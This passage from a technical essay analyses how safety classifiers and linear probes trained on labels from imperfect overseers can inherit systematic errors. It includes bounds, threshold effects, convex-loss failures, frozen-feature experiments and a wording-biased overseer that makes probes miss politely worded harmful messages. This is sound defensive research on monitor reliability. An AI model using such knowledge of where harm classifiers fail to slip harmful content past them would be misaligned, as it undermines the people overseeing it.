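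### Lower and upper bounds on the error

Zhu and colleagues use relative signal strength to bound a classifier's excess error, the share of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best possible classifier. They consider all problems in which the signal strength is above some level κ for all but a share ε of the messages. With n labels and K classes, whatever method a learner uses, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected excess error is at least

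(1 − 1/K)·ε + c·(1/κ)·√(1/n),

where c is a constant. The second term is the cost of limited data, which shrinks as labels accumulate and is larger when the signal is weak. The first term does not depend on n, so more labels from the same overseer cannot reduce it.

They also prove an upper bound for noise-ignorant training, which means fitting the labels as if they were all correct. Its expected excess error is at most

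ε + C·(1/κ)·√(V/n),

apart from logarithmic factors. C is another constant, and V measures how flexible the classifier is. For a linear probe with two classes, V is the number of features plus one.

For the three overseers, the parts of the bounds that remain with unlimited labels are:

| Overseer | Signal where wording fits | Signal where wording clashes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
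| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

B's 25% comes from comparing two possible worlds. In the first, harm depends on content, and B gives the labels. In the second, every crude message is harmful and every polite one benign, and the overseer is right 95% of the time on messages whose wording fits their content and 55% of the time on messages where the two clash. Each kind of message gets the label "harmful" at the same rate in both worlds, so a learner cannot work out which world it is in, however much data it has. But the correct answers for the clashing messages are opposite in the two worlds, so any learner will be wrong about at least half of them in one world or the other. Clashing messages make up half of all messages, so the learner's overall error rate in that world is at least 25%.

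Noise-ignorant training follows the majority of the labels. It makes no mistakes in the second world but gets every clashing message wrong in the first, which gives the 50% in the upper bound. A learner that knew which messages clashed could guess at random on each and get 25% of all messages wrong in either world. If it also knew that most of those labels were wrong, it could reverse them and make no mistakes, but it can't learn either fact from the labels.

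The 25% is therefore a limit on what a method can guarantee, and a particular classifier trained on B's labels could make fewer mistakes. For example, a learner that assumed from the start that wording was irrelevant would do perfectly in B's world, though it would do badly in the other one.

Patterned errors like C's need not do lasting harm. The correct classifier agrees with 70% of C's labels and the wording rule with only 65%, so plain training eventually finds the correct classifier. But learning is slower because C's labels give a weak signal on the clashing messages. The data term in the upper bound depends on 1/κ, and κ is about 0.1 for C and 0.4 for A, so bringing the term down to the same level takes about 16 times as many labels from C as from A.

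Recovery therefore depends on whether wrong labels outnumber right ones in some region, not on whether the errors have a pattern. The threshold is sharp. Lowering an overseer's accuracy on the clashing messages from 55% to 45% raises the final error of plain training from 0% to 50%, and a developer would struggle to detect that drop in accuracy by checking a small sample of the overseer's labels. Angluin and Laird show that under random errors, the lowest disagreement rate among all candidate rules is a good estimate of the overseer's error rate. With B's labels, this method would give 25%, because the wording rule fits them better than the truth does, and the developer would overestimate B's reliability.

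Two further theorems by Zhu and colleagues describe when label errors leave the best classifier unchanged, a property they call immunity. If each input has only one true class, immunity holds exactly when every input is more likely to get its correct label than any particular wrong one. With two classes, the correct label must therefore appear more than half the time. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong if the errors are spread evenly over the other nine. In simulations with evenly spread errors, accuracy stayed close to the best possible until the error rate neared 50% for two classes and 90% for ten, and then fell abruptly.

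The other theorem does not assume that the truth is clear-cut, so it guarantees immunity only if the errors at each input are equally common for every true class and spread evenly over the wrong labels. The error rate can still vary between inputs. The class-dependent overseer from the first section meets the first condition but not the second, so that overseer's labels shift only the borderline cases.

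Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had reached a similar conclusion with a cruder measure. They let s be an upper limit on ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) over all inputs. For the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes, they proved that plain training has an excess error of at most 3s plus a term that vanishes with more data. They also proved that no method can guarantee an excess error below s/16 for this loss.

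Their proof of the lower bound also uses two worlds with identical labels, but there the uncertainty is about borderline content. When s = 0.5, a message in the first world is harmful with probability 2/3, and the overseer misses a quarter of the harmful cases. In the second world, the probability is 1/3, and the overseer wrongly flags a quarter of the benign cases. The overseer labels half of the messages harmful in both worlds, so the learner cannot tell which answer is better, even though the overseer never errs more than a quarter of the time.

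These bounds are too loose to distinguish A from B. A's labelling errors do no lasting harm, but its two flip rates add up to 0.6, so the upper bound allows an excess error of 1.8, which is no limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Zhu and colleagues get a more useful answer by looking at where the errors fall. Both papers still conclude that without further information about the truth, a more elaborate method cannot guarantee much better results than plain training.

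### Alarm thresholds other than one half

All of this assumes that a classifier flags a message when harm is more likely than not. A developer may prefer to require stronger evidence, to avoid blocking ordinary users. Suppose the classifier flags only messages that score at least 0.8, and the overseer labels some clearly harmful kind of content correctly only 60% of the time. The relative signal strength there is 0.2, so this content is learnable according to the theory. But a probe that has learned the overseer's probabilities perfectly gives it a score of 0.6, so the classifier never flags it. Training on more labels would only bring a probe's score closer to 0.6. With A's labels, all harmful content would score 0.7, and the same threshold would miss all of it.

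Menon and colleagues show how far the threshold would have to move. If the error rate at x is ρ(x), the true probability of harm is above a threshold t exactly when

η̃(x) > t + ρ(x)·(1 − 2t).

For t = 0.8, the right threshold on the overseer's scale is 0.56 where the overseer errs 40% of the time and 0.77 where it errs 5% of the time, so choosing the right threshold for a message requires knowing how often the overseer errs on messages like it. Only a threshold of one half does not change with the error rate. Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.2 would catch the badly labelled harmful content, but it would also flag benign content that the overseer labels correctly only 60% of the time, which would score 0.4.

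A developer could instead choose the threshold by experiment, for example so that the alarm sounds on 1% of traffic known to be benign. This approach depends on harmful messages scoring higher than benign ones, not on the exact scores. It can work if every message is clearly harmful or clearly benign and fewer than half the labels are wrong for each kind of message, because harmful messages then score above 0.5 and benign ones below it.

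Ranking messages by score is less reliable when the truth is uncertain. Suppose one message is harmful with probability 0.9 and the overseer errs on such messages 40% of the time, while another is harmful with probability 0.7 and the overseer errs 5% of the time. Their scores, the probabilities that the overseer labels them harmful, are 0.58 and 0.68, so the less dangerous message ranks higher. Menon and colleagues prove that the correct ranking is preserved, and AUC remains a valid training target, if errors are most common where the truth is most uncertain and a further technical condition holds. An overseer who errs mostly on ambiguous messages might meet these conditions, but one who is misled by polite wording would not, because a politely worded request can be plainly harmful.

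### Two assumptions that leave room for features

The upper bound assumes that the classifier can express the rule that best fits the overseer's labels. A linear probe can do this for B if its features include both harmfulness and wording. If harmfulness is coded as +1 for harmful and −1 for benign, and wording as +1 for crude and −1 for polite, logistic regression on a large number of B's labels gives harmfulness a weight of 1.37 and wording a weight of 1.57. These weights reproduce all of B's label probabilities exactly. Because wording has the larger weight, it determines the probe's classification whenever the two features disagree.

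If we remove the wording feature, the probe can no longer separate crude harmful messages from polite ones. B labels 70% of harmful messages correctly overall, so for this probe B is no different from A. The signal strength is 0.4 everywhere, and training recovers the truth. If we remove the harmfulness feature instead, the probe can do no better than chance. The signal strength of an overseer's labels thus depends on which differences between messages the features record.

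More detailed features can also make matters worse. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, a token refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict from right to wrong on 46% of the disinformation replies, and the model rarely gave different verdicts on the same input. If a probe's features did not separate the misjudged replies from the rest, 54% of the labels on these disinformation replies would be right, and the probe could in principle learn to flag them all. If the features did separate them, the misjudged replies would form a region of feature space where nearly all the labels were wrong.

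The lower bound assumes nothing about the truth beyond the signal strength, so it has to allow for the possibility that every crude message is harmful. A developer who could rule that out would no longer face the 25% limit. Self-supervised features might make this possible, for instance if harmful messages formed a group of their own regardless of wording, but the theorems do not establish whether they would. Zhu and colleagues recommend training a simple classifier on features learned without labels, and tested this on human-labelled photographs, but their bounds do not identify which features would help.

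Knowing where the labels came from can also help. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) considers tasks such as toxicity annotation, in which people label the same text differently. It proves that a classifier told which annotator gave each label can beat one trained on everyone's labels together. The improvement is in predicting each annotator's own labels, though, so the developer still has to decide whose labels to treat as correct.

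### Counting mistakes and minimising logistic loss

The bounds for noise-ignorant training apply to a learner that minimises the number of disagreements with the labels, which is often impractical. Angluin and Laird proved that this task is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, even when the candidate rules only require certain yes-or-no features to be present. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, which is convex and so has no false minima where training can get stuck. But its penalty for a wrong answer grows with the model's confidence in that answer, and this can make even random labelling errors harmful.

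In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) consider a broad family of convex losses. For each loss and every rate of random errors between 0 and one half, they construct a dataset that a linear classifier can label perfectly when trained on correct labels. When the labels are randomly flipped at that rate, the linear classifier with the lowest loss gets half of the original examples wrong. The paper is about boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, but *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) notes that the result covers logistic regression, and *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the logistic function among the losses it covers.

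The dataset has four examples, all positive, with two features each. One is at (1, 0), two are at (g, −g) and one is at (g, 5g), where g is small. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature gets all four right. If A flips 30% of the labels at random, the logistic loss on any one example is lowest when its score corresponds to a probability of 0.7. With g = 0.05, a weight of 0.85 on the first feature achieves this for the example at (1, 0), but leaves the others close to 0.5 because their features are so small. A larger weight would push the first example's probability above 0.7, which would increase the loss on its flipped copies by more than it reduced the loss on the correctly labelled ones.

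Increasing the weight on the second feature is more efficient, because it raises the score of the example at (g, 5g) five times as fast as it lowers the score of each example at (g, −g). The loss is lowest with weights of about 0.97 and 1.70, which give the two examples at (g, −g) a probability of 0.49, so the classifier now gets both wrong. Unlike the probes described earlier, this classifier has no offset, but adding a mirror image of each example with the opposite label makes the best offset zero and leaves the result unchanged.

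Long and Servedio show that stopping training early or limiting the size of the weights does not solve the problem in general. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the problem to the linear classifier, proving that it persists for a wider family of losses as long as the classifier is linear. With the same data and losses, a boosting method that builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers finds the best classifier at any rate of random errors below one half. Such classifiers can give all four examples a probability of 0.7, so they can fit one example better without fitting another worse.

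A linear probe on a language model has far more features than this example, and may be flexible enough to avoid the problem. To do so with A's labels, it would need to give every harmful message about the same score, whether the harm is obvious or subtle. If a weighted sum of the features can do that, minimising the logistic loss on enough labels recovers the correct classifier. Otherwise, the guarantee for random errors no longer applies, and the result depends on how the features are arranged.

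## Frozen features and the memorising of wrong labels

The upper bound for noise-ignorant training is looser for more flexible classifiers. A linear probe has limited flexibility, but a large neural network trained end to end, with every weight free to change, can fit almost any labelling of its training data, even a random one. It tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise wrong labels later, and this memorising makes it less accurate on new examples. Ghosh and Lan, in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, list earlier results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained end to end classified 95% of the test images correctly when it learned from correct labels, 87% when the labels had a random error rate of 20%, and 63% when the rate was 80%.

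With ten classes and unlimited data, random errors should do no lasting harm until 90% of the labels are wrong. Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, found that accuracy on medical images fell before the error rate reached the theoretical threshold. They suspect that the wrong labels corrupted the features inside the network. A developer can prevent this by learning the features without labels and freezing them, so that wrong labels affect only the small classifier on top, known as the head.

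A linear head can still memorise some wrong labels. With d features, it can fit any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 examples, unless the examples are arranged in a special way, but it will almost never perfectly fit random labels on many more than 2d examples. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 features, so a linear head on top of it cannot memorise CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels.

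Safety probes don't always have this margin. Llama-3.3-70B, the model McKenzie and colleagues probed, has 8,192 activations per token in each of its 80 layers, so a linear probe on all the layers at once would have about 655,000 features. If a probe has more features than labelled examples, it can memorise every wrong label unless the developer penalises large weights or stops training early.

### Learning error and model error

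Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying How Self-Supervised Features Improve Training from Noisy Labels*, worked out when freezing should help. They split the excess error of a linear head trained on wrong labels into two parts:

excess error = learning error + model error

The model error is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best linear head on the frozen features, which is the head that unlimited correct labels would produce. The learning error is the gap between that head and the one trained on the given labels. Freezing raises the model error, because fine-tuning (training the whole network further) could have adapted the features to the task. But freezing lowers the bound on the learning error, because training can produce fewer classifiers.

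Cheng and colleagues first consider symmetric errors, which are random errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

learning error ≤ √( 2 ln(2|G|/δ) / (N·(1 − eK/(K − 1))²) ).

N is the number of labels, K the number of classes, e the share of wrong labels, and |G| a measure of how many classifiers training can choose from. Symmetric errors thus affect the bound as if the dataset had only N·(1 − eK/(K − 1))² correct labels. For two classes, the factor is (1 − 2e)², as in Angluin and Laird's formula. For ten classes, 50,000 labels are equivalent to about 5,600 correct ones if 60% are wrong, and about 620 if 80% are wrong. That may be enough to train a linear head, but it is very few for a whole network.

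If few labels are wrong, the learning error is small whether or not the features are frozen, so fine-tuning should do better because its model error is lower, but freezing should do better if many are wrong. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a harder collection with 100 classes) and on photographs of cats and dogs. On CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels, the frozen and unfrozen networks had nearly the same best accuracy during training, but the frozen one was more stable as training went on.

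They also consider asymmetric errors, where all the wrong labels for a class go to one particular other class. These are a kind of class-dependent error, and they add a second term to the bound:

learning error ≤ √( 2 ln(2|G|/δ) / (N·(1 − e)²) ) + bias, with bias ≤ e/(1 − e).

If we count mistakes, the bias is e/(1 − e) times the extra share of examples that the trained head assigns to the overseer's favoured wrong class, compared with the best linear head. It measures how far the head has learned to repeat the overseer's mistakes. The bias is at most 0.11 when 10% of labels are wrong and 0.67 when 40% are, and this limit does not shrink as N grows.

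That limit is a worst case. When 40% of labels are wrong, the correct label is still the most common one in every class. The best classifier is then unchanged if the true labels are clear-cut, by Zhu and colleagues' immunity theorem, so the bias can disappear with enough labels and good enough features. Cheng and colleagues advise against freezing when there is bias, because they expect a deeper trainable network to have less of it. They have no theorem for this, only experiments in which deeper networks performed better when trained on wrong labels.

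### Why a linear head is slow to learn random flips

Counting the available classifiers ignores the arrangement of the features, which also affects what a head learns first. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, analysed this with singular values. Suppose we write the features of all training examples as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into patterns across the examples, each with a singular value s that measures how strongly the features express it. We then train a linear head by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, with learning rate r. After t steps, the head has fitted a share

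1 − (1 − r·s²)^t

of the part of the labels that lies along a given pattern. For r = 0.1 and 50 steps, the share is 99.5% if s² is 1, but only 0.5% if s² is 0.001.

Contrastive learning is a pretraining method that compares altered copies of photographs. Xue and colleagues prove that it produces a feature matrix with one large singular value for each sub-class, such as apples or oranges within the class of fruit, and small singular values otherwise. The head learns quickly along the directions with large singular values and slowly along the rest. True labels lie mostly along the fast directions, because all members of a sub-class share the same true label. Random flips vary from one member of a sub-class to the next, so they lie mostly along the slow directions. If training stops before the head fits the flips, it gives each sub-class roughly its majority label.

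The proof assumes that altered photographs are about equally closely related within a sub-class and hardly related across sub-classes. In the ideal case, where sub-classes are equally large and completely separate, the head classifies every training example correctly as long as the share of flipped labels in each sub-class stays below (K − 1)/K for K classes, or 50% for two. Overseer B mislabels 55% of polite harmful messages, so if these messages form their own sub-class, the head learns B's mistake as quickly as it learns the correct labels elsewhere.

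Xue and colleagues also studied fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with 80% of labels flipped. Early in fine-tuning, the network's Jacobian, which describes how its outputs respond to small changes in its weights, takes the place of the feature matrix. Contrastive pretraining hardly improved the match between the strong patterns and the true labels, but it greatly shrank the Jacobian's small singular values, so the network took much longer to memorise wrong labels. The fine-tuned network was more accurate than a linear head at first but later overfitted.

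*Uniform Noise Distribution and Compact Clusters* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on the input. It attributes the benefit of contrastive features to two properties: the true classes form compact, well-separated clusters, and the wrong labels are spread evenly within each true class. For an overseer like B, the second property can hold only if the features don't record wording.

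### Random flips on images

Zhu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on frozen features of CIFAR-10 images, with varying shares of randomly wrong labels. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Features | 0% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong | 80% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Meta's self-supervised image model | 99.3 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 95.5 | 10.1 |
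| ResNet-50, pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels | 92.5 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 10.1 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet with labels | 90.2 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 10.8 |
| Raw pixels | 41.4 | 39.4 | 35.2 | 26.7 | 10.3 |

All four classifiers lose little accuracy up to 50% wrong labels, and all four fall to chance at 90%, as the theory predicts. The raw pixels involve no pretraining, so some of the resistance must come from the simplicity of a linear classifier. The features in the third row were learned from human labels, but for a different collection of photographs. So features don't have to be self-supervised to help against random errors. It seems to be enough that they were learned without the wrong labels.

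Pretraining can also help when the features are not frozen. Ghosh and Lan pretrained a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR images without labels, then fine-tuned the whole network with ordinary training. With 90% of the labels replaced at random, it reached 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.7% for a smaller network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 52.1% and 10.1%. Some replacements matched the true label, so only about 81% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong.

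*Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2021) compared six training methods designed to handle wrong labels. With 80% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, five of the methods had published accuracies between 49% and 90% for networks trained from scratch. On frozen self-supervised features, all six reached between 88% and 90%. The choice of method mattered much less once the wrong labels could no longer affect the features.

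### Asymmetric and input-dependent errors

Frozen features gave less protection when the errors followed a pattern. The usual asymmetric test on CIFAR-100 replaces some labels with the next class in a group of five similar classes. With 40% symmetric errors, Nodet and colleagues' six methods reached between 52% and 66% accuracy on frozen features. With 40% asymmetric errors, every method did worse, and accuracy ranged from 48% to 59%. Fine-tuning raised the asymmetric range to between 59% and 70%. Four of the methods had published asymmetric results for training from scratch, and three of them had done better that way than on frozen features.

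Relative signal strength helps explain the difference between the two types of error. The correct label appears 60% of the time in both cases. Under symmetric errors, each wrong class gets only about 0.4% of the labels, so the signal strength is close to 0.6. Under asymmetric errors, one wrong class gets the remaining 40%, so the signal strength is 0.2. By the upper bound, a signal one third as strong requires about nine times as many labels for the same accuracy, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. Nodet and colleagues suggest that a single linear layer may also be too simple for the task, which Cheng and colleagues would call a model error.

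Under asymmetric errors, pretraining also loses its lead over some methods that train from scratch. With 40% asymmetric errors on CIFAR-100, Ghosh and Lan's pretrained network reached 54.3% accuracy with ordinary training, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training from scratch and 73.7% for ELR, a method that discourages a network from abandoning its early predictions. On CIFAR-10 the gap to ELR was only two percentage points, but the asymmetric errors there affect five of the ten classes, so a nominal rate of 40% makes 20% of all labels wrong. Xue and colleagues similarly found that pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning beat every method without pretraining when 80% of labels were randomly flipped, but that several of those methods did better under 40% asymmetric errors.

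Zhu and colleagues also tested labelling errors that were more likely on some images than others. A linear head on DINOv2 features still reached 98.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 30% of labels were wrong, but only 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%. The same kind of head had reached 99.1% with 50% random errors. The drop is probably because, at an average error rate of 50%, a wrong label outnumbers the correct one in some groups of images. At the same rate, a network trained with a method designed for such errors reached only 54.0%.

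In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with input-dependent errors, accuracy also fell sharply as the error rate rose, even with good self-supervised features. An unfrozen network did better than a frozen one, as it had with asymmetric errors. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to differences in the error rate between classes, and discarded examples until every label was equally common. With this change, ordinary training on self-supervised features, frozen or not, did better than CORES, a method designed for input-dependent errors.

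Balancing also helped with real errors. Clothing1M contains a million photographs from shopping websites, labelled from the surrounding text, and about 38% of the labels are wrong. Ghosh and Lan reached 73.3% accuracy after self-supervised pretraining on these photographs, compared with 68.9% for ordinary training starting from ImageNet features. But they also balanced the classes during training. Cheng and colleagues' network reached 70.9% without balancing and 73.5% with it, so balancing may account for more than half of Ghosh and Lan's improvement.

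Balancing can only correct errors that make some labels too common. Overseer B labels half of all messages harmful, which is the true share, so balancing would not change B's labels.

### Human errors

For CIFAR-N, paid crowd workers relabelled the CIFAR photographs. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. Each of the three "Random" label sets uses one worker's label per image, and "Aggregate" uses the majority label. "Worst" uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which makes 40.21% of its labels wrong. CIFAR-100N has one label per image, and about 40% are wrong.

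Zhu and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to frozen features and chose the settings by cross-validation on the workers' labels, so they needed no clean labels. The table compares the regressions' accuracy on correctly labelled test images with that of ProMix, previously the best method on all six label sets. ProMix trains a whole network and, during training, selects images that appear to be correctly labelled.

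| Training labels | ProMix | Linear head on DINOv2 | Linear head on ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct | – | 99.25 | 92.54 |
| Aggregate | 97.65 | 98.69 | 91.78 |
| Random 1 | 97.39 | 98.80 | 91.66 |
| Random 2 | 97.55 | 98.65 | 91.39 |
| Random 3 | 97.52 | 98.67 | 91.28 |
| Worst | 96.34 | 95.71 | 87.84 |
| CIFAR-100, correct | – | 92.85 | 69.88 |
| CIFAR-100N | 73.79 | 83.17 | 57.95 |

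With DINOv2 features, a method that makes no allowance for wrong labels beat ProMix on five of the six sets, including by more than nine percentage points on CIFAR-100N, and lost narrowly on the sixth, Worst. Zhu and colleagues also tried the sigmoid loss, which limits the penalty for a confident wrong answer. This raised the score on Worst to 96.66%, slightly above ProMix, but lowered the score on CIFAR-100N to 82.03%. A developer without clean labels would have had trouble choosing a loss.

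To understand why 40% wrong labels did so little damage, Zhu and colleagues estimated the relative signal strength for each test image. They trained one linear head on the correct labels and another on Worst, and used their outputs as estimates of the true and given label probabilities. They concluded that at most about 4% of images had no signal. Most of the workers' mistakes were scattered enough that the correct class remained the most common label among images with similar features.

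Zhu and colleagues present the 4% as a conjecture. It is not independent evidence about the workers, because the estimated signal is zero exactly where the two heads choose different classes. The figure largely restates the fall in accuracy from 99.25% to 95.71%. If workers consistently mislabelled a small group of images that a linear head cannot separate from the rest, the error would not show up in the estimate. The figure also depends on the overseer, and would be 50% for B.

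The clearest evidence that freezing prevents memorising comes from another of their experiments, in which the frozen and fine-tuned networks started from the same features. They first trained a linear head on a small version of DINOv2 and then fine-tuned the whole network. With correct CIFAR-10 labels, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%. With the Worst labels, it lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 67.4%, not far above the labels' own accuracy of 60%. Even with the Aggregate labels, only about 9% of which are wrong, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.3%.

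This seems to contradict Nodet and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually beats freezing. But they used six training methods designed to resist wrong labels, three of which also used a small set of clean labels. Cheng and colleagues argue for leaving the network unfrozen based on the best accuracy it reaches at any point during training. Fine-tuning can reach a higher peak than freezing, but a developer who has only the overseer's labels may not notice when accuracy starts to fall.

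### Better features or more resistance to errors

The comparison with ProMix is not a fair test of resistance to wrong labels, because DINOv2 learned from about 142 million images and the CIFAR training sets contain 50,000 each. The features in the last column of the table come from CIFAR-10 images alone, which removes this advantage. With these features, the linear head performs worse than ProMix and the three other leading methods that Zhu and colleagues list, on every label set.

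The two sets of features differ much less in how much accuracy they lose to wrong labels. Replacing correct labels with Worst lowers accuracy by 3.5 percentage points with DINOv2 and 4.7 with the CIFAR-10 features. Replacing correct CIFAR-100 labels with CIFAR-100N lowers it by 9.7 and 11.9 points, respectively. Most of DINOv2's advantage is therefore present even when all the labels are correct.

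Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, avoided outside data by pretraining on the same images they later classified. One test used EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, with up to 40% of the labels randomly wrong. The accuracy of a linear head on frozen DINOv2 features fell from 94.4% with correct labels to 92.6% with 40% wrong. Fine-tuning DINOv2 gave 96.8% and 92.9%. A network pretrained only on EuroSAT images and then fine-tuned did better than both, with 97.6% and 96.2% for the best pretraining method. Pretraining on a huge outside collection is therefore not essential, at least when the images are unlike those in the collection and the errors are random.

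Their experiments on CIFAR can also separate the effect of better features from resistance to errors. They trained all the weights of a small network for ten passes over the data, either from scratch or after contrastive pretraining. If pretraining only improved the features, it should help about as much with correct labels as with wrong ones, so a larger gain with wrong labels is a sign of resistance to errors. The table shows the accuracy from scratch, the accuracy after pretraining, and the gain in percentage points.

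| Dataset | Correct labels | 40% random flips | About 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3 → 88.6 (+5.4) | 73.0 → 82.8 (+9.8) | 72.7 → 78.7 (+6.0) |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2 → 59.4 (+3.2) | 41.4 → 50.4 (+9.0) | 43.9 → 47.6 (+3.7) |

Pretraining raised accuracy by roughly four to six points more with randomly flipped labels than with correct ones. With human errors, the extra gain was only about half a point, which is within the variation between runs. This comparison may slightly understate the gain with human errors, because Szczecina and colleagues pretrained for 50 passes in those experiments and 100 in the ones with random flips, although they found that most of the benefit comes within the first 50. Pretraining still made the network more accurate with human errors, but nearly all of that improvement would have occurred with correct labels too.

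## Which systematic errors pass through the features

A probe on frozen features resists randomly scattered wrong labels because it can't memorise many of them, but it can learn a systematic error without memorising individual labels. With enough labels, training brings the probe's output as close as the features allow to the overseer's average label for each kind of message. If that average is wrong in a way the features can express, the probe repeats the mistake on new messages.

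To see how much of an overseer's error is of this kind, let u be +1 for harmful messages and −1 for benign ones, and let v be +1 for crude messages and −1 for polite ones. Labels are also +1 for "harmful" and −1 for "benign". Overseer A is right 70% of the time, so A's average label is 0.4u. Overseer B's average label is 0.9 for crude harmful messages, −0.1 for polite harmful ones, 0.1 for crude benign ones and −0.9 for polite benign ones, which is 0.4u + 0.5v in all four cases.

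Both overseers get 30% of labels wrong, and each wrong label is off by 2, so the mean squared difference between a label and the truth is 1.2 for both. With A, 0.36 of this comes from error in the average label and 0.84 from scatter around that average. With B, 0.61 comes from error in the average and 0.59 from scatter. More data removes the effect of the scatter but not that of the error in the average.

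### The part of the error that features capture

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out how much of the error in the average reaches a student, meaning the model that learns from the labels. In their main case, the student is the weighted sum of fixed features that best fits unlimited labels under squared loss. Let f be the truth, g the overseer's average label, and e = g − f the overseer's error. Write ‖h‖² for the average of h(x)² over all messages. Fitting by squared loss is a projection P, which keeps the part of a function that the features can express and drops the rest. The student is therefore

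s = Pg = Pf + Pe,

and its own error is

s − f = Pe − (f − Pf).

Pe is a weighted sum of the features. The product of f − Pf with any such sum averages zero, or the projection would have kept more of f. The cross term therefore disappears when we square:

‖s − f‖² = ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

The left side is the student's squared risk. The first term on the right is the part of the truth that the features miss, which correct labels would not reduce. The second is the part of the overseer's error that the features capture. The rest of the overseer's error has no effect on the student.

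B's error is −0.6u + 0.5v. The table applies the identity to three sets of features.

| Features record | Truth missed | B's error captured | Squared risk | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0% |
| Wording only | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 50% |
| Harm and wording | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 50% |

A student given only the harm feature outputs 0.4u, which is too weak but always has the right sign. A student given both features outputs 0.4u + 0.5v, and the sign of that output always matches the wording, so the student is wrong on half of all messages, although only 30% of its training labels were wrong.

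A student trained on A's labels outputs 0.4u whether its features record harm alone or both harm and wording. Overseer C, whose bias towards wording is milder than B's, has an average label of 0.4u + 0.3v. A student with both features inherits this bias and has a squared risk of 0.45, but all its verdicts are right, because an inherited error changes a verdict only where it outweighs the true signal. Squared risk doesn't measure whether verdicts are right. If an overseer errs at random and is right 55% of the time, the student's squared risk is 0.81, which is worse than with B, even though the student never gives a wrong verdict.

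Adding features cannot increase the first term of the identity or decrease the second. If the existing features record only wording, adding a feature that records harm lowers the squared risk from 1.25 to 0.61, but if they record only harm, adding one that records wording raises it from 0.36 to 0.61. A more capable network could therefore produce a better probe when the labels are correct and a worse one when they come from B.

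Li and Cai also prove that an overseer's accuracy is a poor predictor of its value to a student. For a given squared error, a student can inherit none of it, all of it, or any amount in between. For example, a rater who grows stricter towards the end of a shift might be right only 65% of the time. No feature of a message records when the rater read it, so the average label is 0.3u and the student is always right. B is more accurate than this rater but produces a far worse student. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to a student was 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction, and 0.34 when they were structured.

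Unlabelled messages are not enough to determine how much error a student has inherited, because B's labels are equally consistent with two different sets of true labels. Li and Cai calculate how many clean labels are needed to settle such questions. A later section discusses this.

### Penalties, early stopping and prominent features

Developers usually penalise large weights or stop training early, and the result then also depends on how prominently the features record each property. Suppose the features are a·u and b·v, with variances a² and b². Ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the squared loss, multiplies the harm part of the overseer's average label by a²/(a² + λ) and the wording part by b²/(b² + λ). Each part therefore barely changes if its feature's variance is much larger than λ, and shrinks greatly if the variance is much smaller.

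The next table gives the student's output for λ = 0.1, where the prominent feature has a variance of 1 and the faint one 0.1. The percentages are the share of verdicts that are wrong.

| Overseer | No penalty | Penalty, harm prominent | Penalty, wording prominent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40u (0%) | 0.36u (0%) | 0.20u (0%) |
| B | 0.40u + 0.50v (50%) | 0.36u + 0.25v (0%) | 0.20u + 0.45v (50%) |
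| C | 0.40u + 0.30v (0%) | 0.36u + 0.15v (0%) | 0.20u + 0.27v (50%) |

A penalty on large weights protects against the overseer's errors only if the truth is more prominent than the cue that misleads the overseer. When harm is the prominent feature, any λ above about 0.03 corrects B's mistake. But when wording is the prominent feature, the same penalty stops a student from learning the truth from C, which it would have done without the penalty.

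Early stopping works in a similar way, because gradient descent fits prominent directions first. When harm is the prominent feature and the student trains on B's labels with a learning rate of 0.1, it gives correct verdicts for about 160 steps. After that, the wording part overtakes the harm part, and the student gives the wrong verdict on every clashing message. A developer who checked progress against B's labels would see the fit improve throughout.

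Cunningham, Peng and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same variance for their biological-weapons probes. Some properties remain more prominent than others after this rescaling, because a property that affects thousands of activations together still has a larger variance than one that affects a few.

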